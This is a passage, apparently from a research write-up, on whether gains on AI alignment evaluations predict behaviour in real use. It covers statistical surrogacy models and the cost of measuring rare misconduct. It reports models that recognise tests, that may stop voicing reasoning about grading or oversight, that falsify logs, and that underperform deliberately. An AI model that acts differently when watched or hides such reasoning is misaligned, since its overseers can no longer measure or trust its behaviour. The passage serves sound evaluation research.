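A variant that stops mentioning tests is therefore hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed o3 through its training. During the stage before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment evaluations that voiced awareness of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Between a late checkpoint of that stage and the released model, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a scenario about falsifying logs, and misaligned actions fell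 from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become better behaved, or it may have learned not to voice this reasoning, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. In a scenario about deliberate underperformance, both rates rose, so recognising a test does not always make a model look safer.

Comparing only the responses that show no suspicion of a test can bias the result, because the intervention affects which responses those are. If the treated model recognises all the crude scenarios, its remaining responses come only from the subtle ones, while the control model's come from both. A better design gives both arms two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the gain appears only in the obvious version, it probably depends on the model recognising the test.

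Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also directly suppress its recognition of tests. Alexa Pan argued on the AI Alignment Forum that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Sonnet 4 partly because it recognised tests more often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition does not seem to explain all of its improvement.

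### Did past gains on the evaluation predict gains in use?

The most direct evidence would be a record of how past interventions changed both evaluation results and outcomes in use. Schultzberg, writing about products built on language models, uses the term *trial-level surrogacy* for a relationship in which the first change predicts the second. The term comes from medicine, where researchers ask whether drugs that improve a biomarker also help patients live longer. Perfect agreement between a judge and human graders doesn't guarantee such a relationship, because the quality they grade may have little influence on the outcome.

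Schultzberg's model assumes that the true effects of interventions, on the evaluation and on the outcome, follow a joint normal distribution. Let the effects on the evaluation have mean m_S and variance V_S, the effects on the outcome have mean m_Y and variance V_Y, and C be their covariance. If a new intervention gains x points on an evaluation with standard error e, its effect on the outcome has

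expected value = m_Y + [C/(V_S + e²)] × (x − m_S)

variance = V_Y − C²/(V_S + e²)

The squared correlation R² = C²/(V_S × V_Y) measures the strength of the relationship. The developer then chooses an acceptable risk of error, such as 10%. The developer releases the change without further testing if the chance that the outcome fails to improve is at most 10%, and abandons it if the chance that the outcome improves is at most 10%. Otherwise, the developer tests it in a randomised experiment with real users.

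In Schultzberg's main example, R² is 0.6, V_S is 4, V_Y is 0.09, the means are 0.5 and 0.05 points, and e is 1 point. A gain of 2 points on the evaluation has an expected benefit of 0.19 points and a 19% chance of bringing no benefit, so it needs an experiment. Without one, the developer can release changes that gain at least 2.94 points and abandon those that lose at least 3.02. Even with this fairly strong relationship, 80% of changes still need an experiment.

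The measured effects of past interventions also contain noise, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, noise makes up a fifth of the variance in measured evaluation effects and half of the variance in measured outcomes, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the known noise variances before calculating R² corrects for this on average, but the corrected estimate is imprecise. With 200 past interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, its typical error was 0.17.

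How many past interventions are enough depends on how often the developer can accept a badly calibrated rule. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to keep harmful or useless changes to 5% of those released. The average rate was below 5% at every sample size, but individual rules could miss the target:

| Past interventions | Rules that exceeded the 5% target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 400 | 6% |

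These simulations assume that the normal model is correct. Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. A judge rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an experiment.

Once a developer releases changes based on the evaluation alone, it no longer measures their effects in use, so it might not notice if evaluation results became less predictive of those effects. Schultzberg recommends running experiments on a random sample of the changes that the developer would release under this rule.

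### Why alignment outcomes are hard to collect

For serious misconduct, even one reliable outcome takes a great many conversations. In a sample of internal traffic from its coding agent, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations. Detecting that an intervention halved a behaviour this rare takes about 470,000 conversations per arm, so testing 200 past interventions would take 188 million in total. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about ten false alarms for every real case, so people have to check the flagged conversations.

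More data would not solve every problem. Laboratories release few models, and each release combines many changes. A randomised experiment would expose some users to the variant the laboratory believes is more dangerous. If a model successfully deceives people, nobody records the misconduct.

A held-out audit can serve as a substitute for measuring behaviour in use. Chen and colleagues' search, for example, produced benchmark scores for 1,601 methods. Auditing a random sample of them, including some that scored poorly, would show how well gains on the benchmarks predict gains in the audit. It would not show that the benchmarks or the audit predict behaviour in use, since a model might recognise both as tests.

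The analyst should also estimate the relationship separately for each kind of intervention. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of intervention in which the evaluation has no predictive value within either class, but pooling them gives an R² of 0.81 because one class does better on both measures on average. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction matters for alignment, because gains from advice data carried over to the audit but gains from training on test-like scenarios did not. An estimate pooled over interventions mostly of the first kind would greatly overstate how well gains from the second kind carry over.
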